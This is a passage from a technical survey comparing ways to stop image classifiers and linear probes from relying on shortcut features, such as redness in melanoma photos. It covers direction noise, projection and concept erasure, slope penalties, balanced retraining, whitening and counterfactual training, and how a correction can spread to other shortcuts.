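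Adding noise along other directions would test whether the choice of direction matters. A completely random vector would be a weak test because, in 768 dimensions, its cosine similarity to the red direction would typically be about 0.04, so the noise would barely affect the probe's response to red. A stricter test would shuffle the activations among the non-melanoma images, form strong and weak groups of the same sizes, and scale the resulting direction to the length of the original. Another would use the direction of an unrelated component, such as one for hair. If noise along these directions also reduced the fall to about 5 points, the improvement would have little to do with redness.

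Such a comparison needs many directions, as Rahman and colleagues found with a similar control. They first tested their audit on one classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels, and it correctly found no effect. When they later examined 18 such classifiers, some also gave statistically significant responses. They could distinguish the real effects from these responses only by comparing the size of the real effects with the whole set.

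Adding equal noise in all directions would test whether the probe needed a specific correction or just smaller weights. The noise along v should be as strong as in the original experiment, with the same amount in every other direction, because spreading the original total over hundreds of dimensions would leave almost none along v. If the general noise worked as well without lowering accuracy on unedited images, nobody would need to find the shortcut first. That result seems unlikely if redness varies a lot between photographs, because general noise acts like a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights least along high-variance directions.

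Projection would delete each embedding's component along v before retraining, so the probe could not use it. If the melanoma accuracy still fell by about 5 points, the remaining sensitivity would come from effects of the red edit outside v, and a better direction would help more than stronger noise. If the fall disappeared, the noise was too weak to stop the probe from using v.

### One shortcut, one archive and one encoder

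The experiment targeted redness, but ISIC 2019 contains other shortcuts. The ResNet50 in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* also used rulers and a bluish tint to recognise melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues did not test whether their corrected probe had come to depend more on cues like these.

The test photographs also came from the same archive as the training photographs, so before editing, redness was related to the diagnosis in much the same way in both sets. A test on another hospital's images would show whether the correction helps when that relation changes naturally. Performance can drop sharply when a network is tested on a different collection of skin images. One network that Rahman and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.833 on the collection it was trained on and 0.673 on ISIC 2020.

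The features that classifiers rely on can also change with the training data. Rahman and colleagues found a response to pigmentation in classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and in all six they trained on HAM10000, another skin-image collection. The response to regression structures, scar-like areas in a lesion, did not carry over. A response to redness might or might not carry over, and Dreyer and colleagues tested redness with only one encoder, which may not represent colour in a typical way.

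## Choosing between direction noise and other corrections

The melanoma experiment compared direction noise only with an uncorrected probe, but several other methods also address reliance on the shortcut. Some need images labelled for the shortcut, some need edited photographs, and one needs neither. For a linear probe, several are closely related to direction noise.

### Projection and erasure

Projection deletes the concept direction from every embedding instead of blurring it. With v of length one, the simplest form is

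x′ = x − (v · x)v

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), the companion of Augmentive ClArC, also adds back a constant, (v · z)v, where z is the average embedding of images without the artifact. This keeps those images roughly where they were. For a linear probe, this amounts to replacing w with w − (w · v)v and adjusting the bias, so it can work without retraining. Delzer and Bender explain that the projection alone is enough when the artifact occurs in only one class, because the faulty boundary and the ideal one then agree on images without the artifact. Otherwise, the classifier may need fine-tuning after the projection.

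Researchers who want to hide a concept such as gender from a classifier have developed more refined projections. If we subtract the mean from the embeddings first, the versions for a yes-or-no concept all have the form

x′ = x − (f · x)v, with f · v = 1

Here f measures how much of the concept an embedding contains, and v is the direction that we subtract. Three methods differ only in f:

- Spectral attribute removal (SAL) uses f = v, as in the simple projection above.
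- Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses a multiple of Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is now the covariance of all the embeddings. It measures the concept with a filter direction and subtracts along the pattern direction, which changes the embeddings as little as possible on average.
- SPLICE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced, makes f perpendicular to the covariance between the embeddings and the label. The projection then leaves that covariance unchanged.

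The choice of f makes no difference if we retrain the probe without a penalty on its weights. Let θ be the weights of a probe trained on x′. Its score, leaving out the bias, is

θ · x′ = θ · x − (f · x)(θ · v) = u · x, where u = θ − (θ · v)f

So the probe is also a linear classifier on the original embeddings, with weights u, and u · v = 0 because f · v = 1. We can get any u with u · v = 0 by setting θ = u. The possible classifiers are therefore the same for every f: all linear classifiers whose output doesn't change along v. Training minimizes the loss over this set, and Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that the predictions are identical for every f whenever the loss has a unique minimum. Direction noise approaches the same classifier as σ grows.

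A ridge penalty changes this. Many values of θ give the same u, and the shortest has squared length

‖u‖² − (u · f)²/‖f‖²

so the penalty favours classifiers with weight along f. The choice of f also matters if we keep the old weights, because they then act on different embeddings.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested both cases. For the first, they used short biographies to predict whether someone was a professor, and removed gender. They retrained a ridge-penalised classifier and tested it on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. As they strengthened the correlation between the two in training, SPLICE increasingly outperformed SAL and LEACE in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

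For the second case, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters applied the projections to language models without retraining, to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender information, such as that a waitress is a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE each brought this factor to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factor for factual gender was originally 15.7, and became 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. So SPLICE preserved the factual information but exaggerated it. They warn that SPLICE can distort embeddings, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

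These three methods are designed to stop any linear classifier from predicting the concept, which is more than shortcut correction requires. They do this by deleting the covariance between embedding and concept over all images, which also removes part of the class difference when concept and class are correlated. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the uncorrected weights were (1, 0.6), deleting the difference of means over all images and retraining gives weights proportional to (1, −0.6). Because the second weight has changed sign, the probe now does badly on typical images, and its worst-group accuracy is again 57%.

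Moderate noise along the same faulty direction raised worst-group accuracy to 62%. Noise therefore has an advantage when the direction is doubtful, because its strength can be adjusted. The better remedy is to estimate v within one class, as Delzer and Bender did for P-ClArC. A linear classifier may still be able to predict the concept from the class, but this is harmless if the only aim is to stop the probe from using the shortcut.

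### Penalising the slope directly

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) is the slope penalty from *From Hope to Safety*, described earlier. For a linear probe with two classes, it adds λ(w · v)² to the training loss, so under squared loss it matches direction noise when λ = σ². A very large λ has the same effect as projection followed by retraining, so we can move from no correction to full projection by raising λ or σ.

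The penalty uses the same estimated direction as the noise but no random draws, so the result doesn't depend on a particular sample of noise. Noise works with training software that doesn't allow a custom loss, but there is otherwise little reason to prefer it for an ordinary linear probe.

With more than two classes, RR-ClArC can also exempt some of them. Each class k has its own weight vector wₖ, and the penalty becomes

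λ(Σₖ mₖ wₖ · v)²

where mₖ is zero for any class that may legitimately use the concept. This would help if redness were a shortcut for one diagnosis and a real sign of another. Direction noise, like projection, affects all the classes.

Delzer and Bender found RR-ClArC difficult to tune in whole networks. They searched values of λ from 0.1 to ten million, and small changes in the settings sometimes changed the accuracy drastically. Part of the difficulty was choosing which layer to apply the penalty to. A probe on frozen embeddings has only one layer, and its loss stays convex with the penalty added, so tuning should be easier.

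### Correcting only the images with the shortcut

Projection also changes images that don't contain the artifact. Reactive ClArC, which Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the correction only under a chosen condition, such as when a detector finds the artifact. For a linear probe, this means using the weights w − (w · v)v for images that score above the detector's threshold and the original weights w for the rest.

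Applying a correction only when a detector finds the artifact suits artifacts that are either present or absent, such as a ruler or a band-aid. It suits redness less well, because the component in the melanoma experiment was active on at least three-quarters of the images. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and the score would jump as an image crossed it. The method also fails whenever the detector misses the artifact. Delzer and Bender mention Reactive ClArC as the newest ClArC method, but it appeared too late for their comparison.

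Switching off an SAE component by setting aⱼ to zero likewise changes an embedding only if the component was active, and it lowers the probe's score by the component's relevance. This requires an SAE and someone to judge which components are spurious, but no retraining or shortcut labels. The probe can still use the concept through other components or through the part of the embedding that the SAE doesn't reproduce. Removing 40 artifact neurons from the melanoma network described earlier left it sensitive to red for a similar reason.

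The best-known test of this approach is SHIFT, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks and colleagues (2024). They trained a classifier on a language model's internal vectors for biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender. A person then inspected the SAE features that the classifier used and switched off those related to gender. This made the classifier much better at identifying professions regardless of gender, and retraining it helped further.

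Tim Hua's 2025 follow-up found that switching off features at the very start of the model, before it combines information from different words, was enough to remove most of the bias. Those features are tied to individual words, so SHIFT's success shows that SAEs can isolate words such as "she" and "her". A red tint has no such obvious markers, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would work there.

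### Retraining on balanced groups

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small dataset with balanced groups. In the two-coordinate example, balancing changes the difference between the class means from (1, 0.6) to (1, 0), so the probe gives the shortcut no weight. DFR doesn't require estimating a direction, and it doesn't matter how the embedding represents the shortcut.

But DFR needs shortcut labels, and the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset would contain 224 images, 56 from each of the four groups.

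Too little data can make DFR ineffective. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the balanced set contained eight images from each of four groups, all taken from the original training data. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before the correction, so the loss was near zero and fine-tuning barely changed the weights. In the one dataset with 93 images per group, average accuracy over the groups rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced DFR, recommend using images the network has not seen in training.

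### Whitening the embeddings

Whitening, described earlier as a remedy for the ridge penalty's preference for high-variance directions, requires no knowledge of the shortcut. In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues reported that it raised a probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. Scaling each coordinate separately, a more common step, did 23.6 points worse than whitening. They had first fine-tuned the embedding network on Waterbirds, so the gain may differ for a frozen general-purpose model.

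They also combined whitening with three other corrections. Adding whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds and made no significant difference to DFR on the other two benchmarks. The only significant loss was 0.8 points, with a different method on the language benchmark.

A theorem from the same work shows what whitening leaves in place. It concerns simulated data like those described earlier. Let q be the variance of the noise in the core feature and in the shortcut, and let ρ be the correlation between the shortcut and the label. For large samples with even more irrelevant dimensions, the whitened probe's weights, adjusted for the scale of each feature, approach

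core: (1 + q − ρ²) / ((1 + q)² − ρ²)

shortcut: ρq / ((1 + q)² − ρ²)

The weights no longer depend on the scale of the shortcut. With q = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8, they are 0.97 on the core feature and 0.02 on the shortcut, so whitening almost eliminates the shortcut. But with q = 1 they are 0.40 and 0.24, because the shortcut adds useful information about the training labels when the core feature is noisy. Whitening does not discourage the probe from using that information. Direction noise does, by making the shortcut less informative.

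### Counterfactual training compared with projection

A counterfactual is a version of an image that someone has changed in order to change the classifier's answer. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses such images as training data. In the version by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, it works as follows:

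1. Move an image's embedding along one concept direction towards the other side of the probe's boundary.
2. Turn the new embedding back into a picture with an image generator.
3. If the new picture changes the classifier's answer, ask a teacher, either a person or a trusted model, whether the true class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the picture to the training set with its original label. Otherwise, discard it.
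5. Fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set.

If the classifier uses gender to recognise blond hair, this method produces pictures of the rare combinations, such as blond men. It can work even when the training data contain no such pictures.

Their October 2026 paper contains the most direct comparison with projection. It measures success by "Gain", which is based on average group accuracy, the plain average of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and shortcut:

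Gain = 100 × (corrected − original) / (100 − original)

A correction that raises average group accuracy from 60% to 80% therefore has a Gain of 50. A correction that produces a perfect classifier has a Gain of 100, and one that lowers average group accuracy has a negative Gain.

The experiments used two datasets in which the shortcut matched the label in 98% of training images. In Square, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the background brightness. In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The Square probe used a small network trained to output the positions and brightnesses in the picture, and the CelebA probe used CLIP embeddings. The test sets had 1,000 images with balanced groups.

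*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), a workshop paper from January, describes an earlier version of the experiment. It gives average group accuracy, from which we can calculate Gain.

| Dataset and version | Projection | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Square, January | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| Square, October | 53.4 | 84.7 |
| CelebA, January | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| CelebA, October | 22.6 | 70.6 |

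Counterfactual training did best in every comparison, but its lead depends on the version. Projection did about equally well in the January and October versions, while the Gain from counterfactual training on CelebA almost doubled. By October the researchers had replaced a lossy method of regenerating the pictures and changed how far each edit moves the embedding, so better counterfactuals probably explain most of the increase.

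The comparison also helped counterfactual training by giving it a teacher, which projection did not have. The teacher was a classifier trained on data without the shortcut, and it could judge hair colour reliably for both men and women. The October comparison is also based on a single training run.

Asking the teacher for fewer judgements can reduce the Gain. Bender and colleagues asked for one judgement per direction, based on a collage of examples, instead of one per picture. In small networks trained from scratch, the Gain on Square was 80.1, compared with 79.2 for one judgement per picture, but on CelebA it fell from 32.7 to 20.9.

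### Redundant directions and what they imply for noise

Bender and colleagues attribute the poor results of projection to redundancy. On this view, a large image model represents a concept along several directions, so deleting one leaves the others for the probe to use, while editing the picture changes the concept along all of them at once. They did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to train a new gender detector on the projected embeddings and see how well it works.

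Errors in the direction are another possible cause. The researchers estimated the concept directions from training data in which gender and hair colour almost always went together, so the direction for gender could easily have included some hair colour. Projection would then delete part of the core feature. Bender and Morik mention this risk themselves and argue that adding edited images is less sensitive to errors in the directions.

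Redundancy would also make noise along a single direction less effective. This is an inference, because neither paper tested direction noise, but a small calculation shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose the concept raises two coordinates by 1 each, the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.9, and the class means differ by 0.6 in each because of the shortcut. A probe without correction gives each coordinate a weight of about 0.32, so adding the concept raises its score by 0.63. Adding very strong noise to the first coordinate alone removes its weight, but retraining raises the second coordinate's weight to 0.60. Adding the concept then raises the score by 0.60, only 5% less than before.

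Noise along the diagonal, where both coordinates rise together, would reduce the effect to zero. This diagonal is the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without the concept. Noise along a single direction can therefore work even when the concept is encoded redundantly, as long as that direction is the whole average shift. Redundancy is a stronger objection to using one SAE component's vector, which may cover only part of the shift. Dreyer and colleagues used a difference of means in the melanoma experiment, so their noise should have covered every direction along which redness shifted the embeddings on average.

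The average direction can still fail if the concept changes different images in different ways. Redness from sunburn and redness from warm lighting might move embeddings along different directions, and a probe insensitive to the average of the two could still respond to each. Counterfactual training avoids this by measuring the change in each image separately. One could do the same with noise by editing each photograph, recording the change dᵢ in its embedding, and adding random multiples of dᵢ. Under squared loss, the penalty for image i would be σ²(w · dᵢ)². This would need edited photographs but no teacher, provided the edits leave the true class unchanged.

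### The reproducibility study of April 2026

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under much harsher conditions than most earlier studies. The five were DFR, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD and Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. They trained small networks (ResNet-18) from scratch on five datasets: the brightness task, smiling faces with a watermark, hair colour, tissue from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. The first four datasets each had two versions, one with a rare group in each class and one with a single rare group, for a total of nine settings.

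Eight of the nine settings had only 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The table shows the published results averaged over all nine settings, using the runs in which the four methods that need shortcut labels received correct ones.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Settings where it ranked first |
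|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

The last column refers to average group accuracy. CFKD's lead was larger on this measure than on worst-group accuracy, but CFKD did not help in one of the two hospital settings. Only P-ClArC and Group DRO improved average group accuracy in all nine settings.

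The settings chosen for each method were unreliable, because two validation images give little information about a whole group. This affected P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, since both had many settings. CFKD used fixed settings, and its teacher's judgements determined when training stopped. As in the October comparison, that teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data. Bender, one of the study's two authors, also developed CFKD.

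Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with shortcut labels from an automatic method that groups images by the evidence behind the network's decisions. The method produced usable labels in only five of the nine settings. With these labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on smiling faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0% in one version. CFKD was unaffected because it doesn't need shortcut labels.

None of these classifiers was a probe on a frozen general-purpose model, so the ranking may not carry over. Projection could do worse on such a probe, which can only apply it after the last frozen layer. P-ClArC worked best on the brightness task when the researchers applied it right after the first layer, and it did badly on hair colour at the deepest layers. CFKD's advantage is more likely to carry over, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned only the last layer in that method.

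In October, Bender and colleagues also compared CFKD with the same four methods, but their Square figures for the older methods are almost exactly the April results converted to Gain. They added one new case, telling crocodiles from lizards when the whole background is the shortcut. CFKD had a Gain of 16.3 and RR-ClArC 10.7, while DFR had no effect and P-ClArC made the classifier worse (−5.0). A varied background is plausibly a shortcut that one direction cannot describe.

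### When each method fits

Neither comparison included direction noise, so its place in the table is based on its mathematical relation to projection and the slope penalty, and on the melanoma experiment.

| Method | What it needs | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction noise | A concept direction | The direction is uncertain and a partial correction is enough | Misses effects of the shortcut outside the direction |
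| Slope penalty (RR-ClArC) | A concept direction and a custom loss | As for noise, or some classes may use the concept | As for noise, and can be hard to tune in whole networks |
| Projection (P-ClArC, LEACE, SPLICE) | A concept direction or concept labels | The direction is accurate, or retraining is impossible | Deletes core features if the direction includes them |
| Conditional correction | A concept direction and a detector | The artifact is clearly present or absent | The detector misses the artifact |
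| Switching off SAE components | An SAE and human judgement | A few components capture the shortcut | The concept remains elsewhere in the embedding |
| Balanced retraining (DFR) | Shortcut labels and enough images in every group | Rare combinations are available | The smallest group is too small |
| Whitening | Only the embeddings | The shortcut is unknown | The shortcut is informative, not just large in scale |
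| Counterfactual training (CFKD) | An image generator and a reliable teacher | Rare combinations are missing, or the shortcut takes many forms | Poor edits or a poor teacher |

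## Whether the robustness reaches beyond the targeted shortcut

A probe retrained with noise along the redness direction could be robust in four senses, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

| Robustness to | Example for the melanoma probe | What the melanoma experiment tested |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept in other forms | Sunburn, warm lighting, another camera | One artificial form: scaling the red channel |
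| Related concepts | Pink tints, visible blood vessels | The relevance of a pink component, but not accuracy |
| Unrelated shortcuts | Rulers, hair, a bluish tint | No test reported |
| New data in general | Photographs from another hospital | No test reported |

Dreyer and colleagues estimated the direction from naturally red photographs and tested the probe on artificially reddened ones, so the improvement carried over from one form of redness to another. The pink component also lost relevance, which suggests that the method may affect related concepts. For unrelated shortcuts and new data, we must rely on the mathematics and on experiments with other corrections.

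### What the noise does to other concepts

The closed form for a linear discriminant predicts the effect on any other concept. Let v be the direction that receives the noise and v′ the direction in which the other concept moves an embedding. Multiplying the new weights by v′ gives

w · v′ = w₀ · v′ − k(v′ᵀΣ⁻¹v), where k = σ²(w₀ · v) / (1 + σ²vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The quantity v′ᵀΣ⁻¹v measures how much the two directions overlap, accounting for how embeddings vary within a class. Suppose the probe treats both concepts as evidence for the same class. If the overlap is positive, the noise also lowers the probe's sensitivity to the other concept, and strong noise may reverse it. If the overlap is zero, the sensitivity stays the same, and if it is negative, the sensitivity rises.

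Two forms of redness probably overlap a lot, so robustness to one should partly carry over to the other. There is no such reason to expect a benefit for an unrelated shortcut, and the probe may come to depend on that shortcut more.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates: a core feature and two shortcuts, s₁ and s₂. Within each class, every coordinate has variance 1, and the only correlation is 0.5, between the two shortcuts. If the class means differ by δ = (1, 2, 1), the probe's weights are Σ⁻¹δ = (1, 2, 0). The weight on s₂ is zero because the difference of 1 in s₂ is exactly what its correlation with s₁ would produce from the difference of 2 in s₁.

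Editing s₁ alone and measuring how the embeddings change would give the direction of the s₁ axis, (0, 1, 0). Unlimited noise along this direction changes the weights to (1, 0, 1), so the probe stops using s₁ but relies on s₂ instead. The difference of means within one class gives a different direction, the pattern direction (0, 1, 0.5), because images with more of s₁ also tend to have more of s₂. Unlimited noise along the pattern direction gives the ideal weights, (1, 0, 0).

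The pattern direction does much worse if s₂ is a stronger shortcut. With δ = (1, 2, 2), the original weights are (1, 1.33, 1.33). Noise along the s₁ axis changes them to (1, 0, 2). Noise along the pattern direction changes them to (1, −0.67, 1.33), which reverses the sign of the weight on s₁ and leaves the weight on s₂ unchanged.

This happens because noise changes the weights only along Σ⁻¹v. The pattern direction v is the column of Σ that belongs to s₁, so Σ⁻¹v = (0, 1, 0), and only the weight on s₁ can change. Unlimited noise forces w · v = w₁ + 0.5w₂ to zero. Since w₂ stays at 1.33, w₁ must be −0.67. The sign change in the melanoma probe could therefore come from a second shortcut that the probe still uses.

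The next table shows the accuracy these weights give, assuming equal class sizes and normally distributed embeddings. "Reversed" means the shortcut's gap between the classes has the opposite sign in the test data.

| δ | Noise | Weights | As in training | s₁ reversed | s₂ reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | None | (1, 2, 0) | 87% | 25% | 87% | 25% |
| (1, 2, 1) | s₁ axis | (1, 0, 1) | 76% | 76% | 50% | 50% |
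| (1, 2, 1) | Pattern | (1, 0, 0) | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| (1, 2, 2) | None | (1, 1.33, 1.33) | 90% | 58% | 58% | 19% |
| (1, 2, 2) | s₁ axis | (1, 0, 2) | 87% | 87% | 25% | 25% |
| (1, 2, 2) | Pattern | (1, −0.67, 1.33) | 78% | 95% | 16% | 46% |

With δ = (1, 2, 2), both corrections raise accuracy with s₁ reversed from 58% to 87% or 95%, but accuracy with s₂ reversed falls from 58% to 25% or 16%. Testing only s₁ would miss this loss. Milder noise does less damage, but even if noise along the s₁ axis only halves the sensitivity to s₁, accuracy with s₂ reversed falls to 41%.

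Pattern noise causes this fall without changing the weight on s₂. After the correction, s₁ no longer helps the probe reach the right answer when s₂ points to the wrong one. The within-class spread of the scores also shrinks, so adding one unit of s₂ shifts the score by 0.87 within-class standard deviations, up from 0.53. Comparing weights before and after a correction can therefore miss an increase in reliance on a shortcut.

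One remedy is to add independent noise along both shortcut directions, but this requires finding the second shortcut first. Under squared loss, the noise adds a penalty of σ₁²(w · v₁)² + σ₂²(w · v₂)². With unlimited noise, the weights become (1, 0, 0) for either δ, and accuracy is 69% in all four columns.

### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Li and colleagues described this problem in 2023 in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In their benchmark, UrbanCars, a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and a second object, such as a farm animal, also matches the type of car in 95%.

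*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) quotes figures from earlier work for an ordinarily trained network, which had 97.6% accuracy on images like those in training. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when the background conflicted with the car, 11.2 points when the object did, and 69.2 points when both did. The combined loss is far larger than the sum of the two separate losses because, when only one shortcut misleads the network, it can still use the other.

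Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another. Alavi tested Just Train Twice (JTT) on UrbanCars. JTT retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong. It cut the accuracy drop from a conflicting background from 8.3 to 1.2 points, but the drop from a conflicting object grew from 10.1 to 16.4 points. The object drop varied by almost 5 points between the three training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2% over the same runs.

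### A theory of partial coverage

Alavi explains how both can happen at once. In the model, a core feature and several shortcuts each take one of two values, and each agrees with the label with some fixed probability. Given the label, they are all independent of one another. A correction "covers" a shortcut by replacing it with a random value in every training example. The salience of a feature that agrees with the label with probability ρ is

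s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Take logistic regression with unlimited data, and an image whose core feature points to the right class. Alavi proves that the classifier gets this image right exactly when

s(core) + Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that agree) − Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that disagree) > 0

The same kind of rule holds for the max-margin classifier on noiseless data, with the squared size of each feature as its salience.

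One of the paper's examples has a core feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts that agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their saliences are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41, respectively. When only the 88% shortcut disagrees with the label, subtracting its salience from the sum of the other three gives about 2.7, so the classifier is right. Covering the 95% shortcut removes its 2.94, which lowers the total to about −0.2 and makes the classifier wrong.

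Yet in the worst case, when all the shortcuts disagree with the core feature, the sum improves from −4.0 to −1.0. Covering the 88% shortcut as well raises it to about 1.0, so the classifier gets every group right even though it still uses the 60% shortcut. In general, worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows, although accuracy on particular groups can. Coverage is sufficient once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, and covering the most salient shortcuts first reaches that point in the fewest steps.

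If shortcuts are independent within each class, unlimited noise along one shortcut's axis has much the same effect as covering that shortcut. Its weight goes to zero and the other weights don't change. All the harm in Alavi's model therefore comes from losing a shortcut that happened to help.

The independence assumption matters, though, because in the two-shortcut example, with a correlation of 0.5, noise along the s₁ axis also increased the weight on s₂. The guarantee about the worst group also doesn't hold for noise along a pattern direction, since in the second case the lowest accuracy in the row fell from 19% to 16%.

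The theory also covers mistakes in the training edits. Some pipelines generate edited images automatically and use a second model, the validator, to reject edits that changed the true class. Suppose that the core feature agrees with the label with probability p, that R is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and that q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ). The classifier gets every group right only if the share of accepted edits that altered the core feature is below

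(p − q) / (2p − 1)

In the example, this limit is 33% with the two strongest shortcuts covered and 50% with all three covered. Direction noise avoids this kind of mistake because it doesn't need edited images. The nearest equivalent mistake is using a direction contaminated by the core feature. Noise along that direction weakens the core feature, so the remaining shortcuts can outweigh it more easily.

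### Experiments on partial coverage

In simulations, the theory correctly predicted whether accuracy on a group would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the covered shortcuts kept some weight. Moderate direction noise also leaves some weight on the targeted shortcut, so it should cause smaller losses and smaller gains.

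The next experiment trained small networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs. Each picture had a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on similar pictures but 0.0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

Along the way, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and an uncovered one disagreed. The theory was wrong about groups in which every disagreeing shortcut was already covered. It predicted no change, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The core feature was weak in these networks, and the shortcuts had been helping them classify images correctly where it failed.

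The most direct test of whether robustness spreads used eight shortcuts. Alavi targeted four of them and measured accuracy on groups in which only the other four could disagree with the label. Accuracy on these groups fell by 42.4 points on average (±1.6). Of the 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none got better.

The effect was much smaller on real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a watermark to some pictures. The background matched the bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned.

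| Covered | Only the background conflicts | Only the watermark conflicts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Correcting for one shortcut raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 27 points but lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on images where the other shortcut conflicted with the label. For someone who can correct for only one shortcut, the gain outweighs the loss. However, the result was fragile when only the background was corrected for. Pasting in a bird of the wrong class in 5% of the edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

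The same experiment included a CLIP vision transformer, both fine-tuned and with a linear probe. Alavi reports that all the average changes went in the predicted direction. This is the closest match to the direction-noise setting, although the correction used exact image edits instead of noise.

Retraining only the last layer gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy on the birds when both shortcuts were covered, but only 19.0% on the cats and dogs, because the frozen network had never learned to represent the animals properly. A frozen encoder limits direction noise in the same way.

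### Related concepts and new data

Robustness is more likely to spread when concepts leave similar traces in an image. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that people can hardly see, such as those left by JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the camera model. These can become shortcuts because people photograph and process different subjects differently. For example, football pictures are usually taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

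Stojnić and colleagues left each image model fixed and trained a linear layer on top of its embeddings. They trained a linear classifier to predict the JPEG settings from the layer's output, and trained the layer to make that impossible without moving the embeddings far. The training used only JPEG labels, but sensitivity to other traces, such as resizing and the camera model, fell too. They point out that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result. The models recognised the content of the pictures as well as before or slightly better.

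Overlapping directions could explain the disagreement. Artificially strengthening the link between JPEG settings and class labels in a training set also made the resulting networks better at recognising resizing, camera make and aperture. Apparently the networks had learned a general sensitivity to fine pixel detail, and a correction that reduces this sensitivity helps against all these shortcuts. A car's background and a nearby farm animal have less in common, so correcting for one may do less to help with the other.

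How much a correction seems to spread also depends on how one measures it. In the two-shortcut example with δ = (1, 2, 2), pattern noise leaves the response to an edit of s₂ alone at 1.33. But when s₂ varies naturally, s₁ partly varies with it, and the response to this combined variation falls from 2 to 1. Someone who compared only naturally occurring images would therefore conclude that the correction had helped against s₂.

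Stojnić and colleagues also measured accuracy on corrupted images (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). The linear layer often improved accuracy, most of all for models that had been very sensitive to image traces, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive models such as DINOv2.

In a separate experiment, they trained a ResNet-50 with added colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. Its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These changes to the training images remove much more than camera and compression traces, so the gains are weak evidence that correcting one shortcut helps on new data.

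An experiment with text suggests that broad coverage may matter more than precise targeting. Alavi trained classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on HANS, a set of examples designed to defeat common shortcuts. Ordinary training gave 59.0% accuracy. Training on selected kinds of rewritten sentences gave 62.3–62.8%, depending on the selection method, while training on all 12 kinds gave 64.7%. The equivalent for a probe would be adding noise along many suspected shortcut directions at once. This might help more on new data than strong noise along one direction, but each added direction also restricts how the probe can use its core features.

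### Cues that persist after a correction

Even for the targeted shortcut, a good score on the worst group doesn't show that the shortcut has stopped influencing predictions. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared images with copies from which they had removed a cue, such as the original background. They ran both versions through a network and, one layer at a time, replaced the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. If the prediction then matched the one for the copy, the cue's influence could still be removed at that layer.

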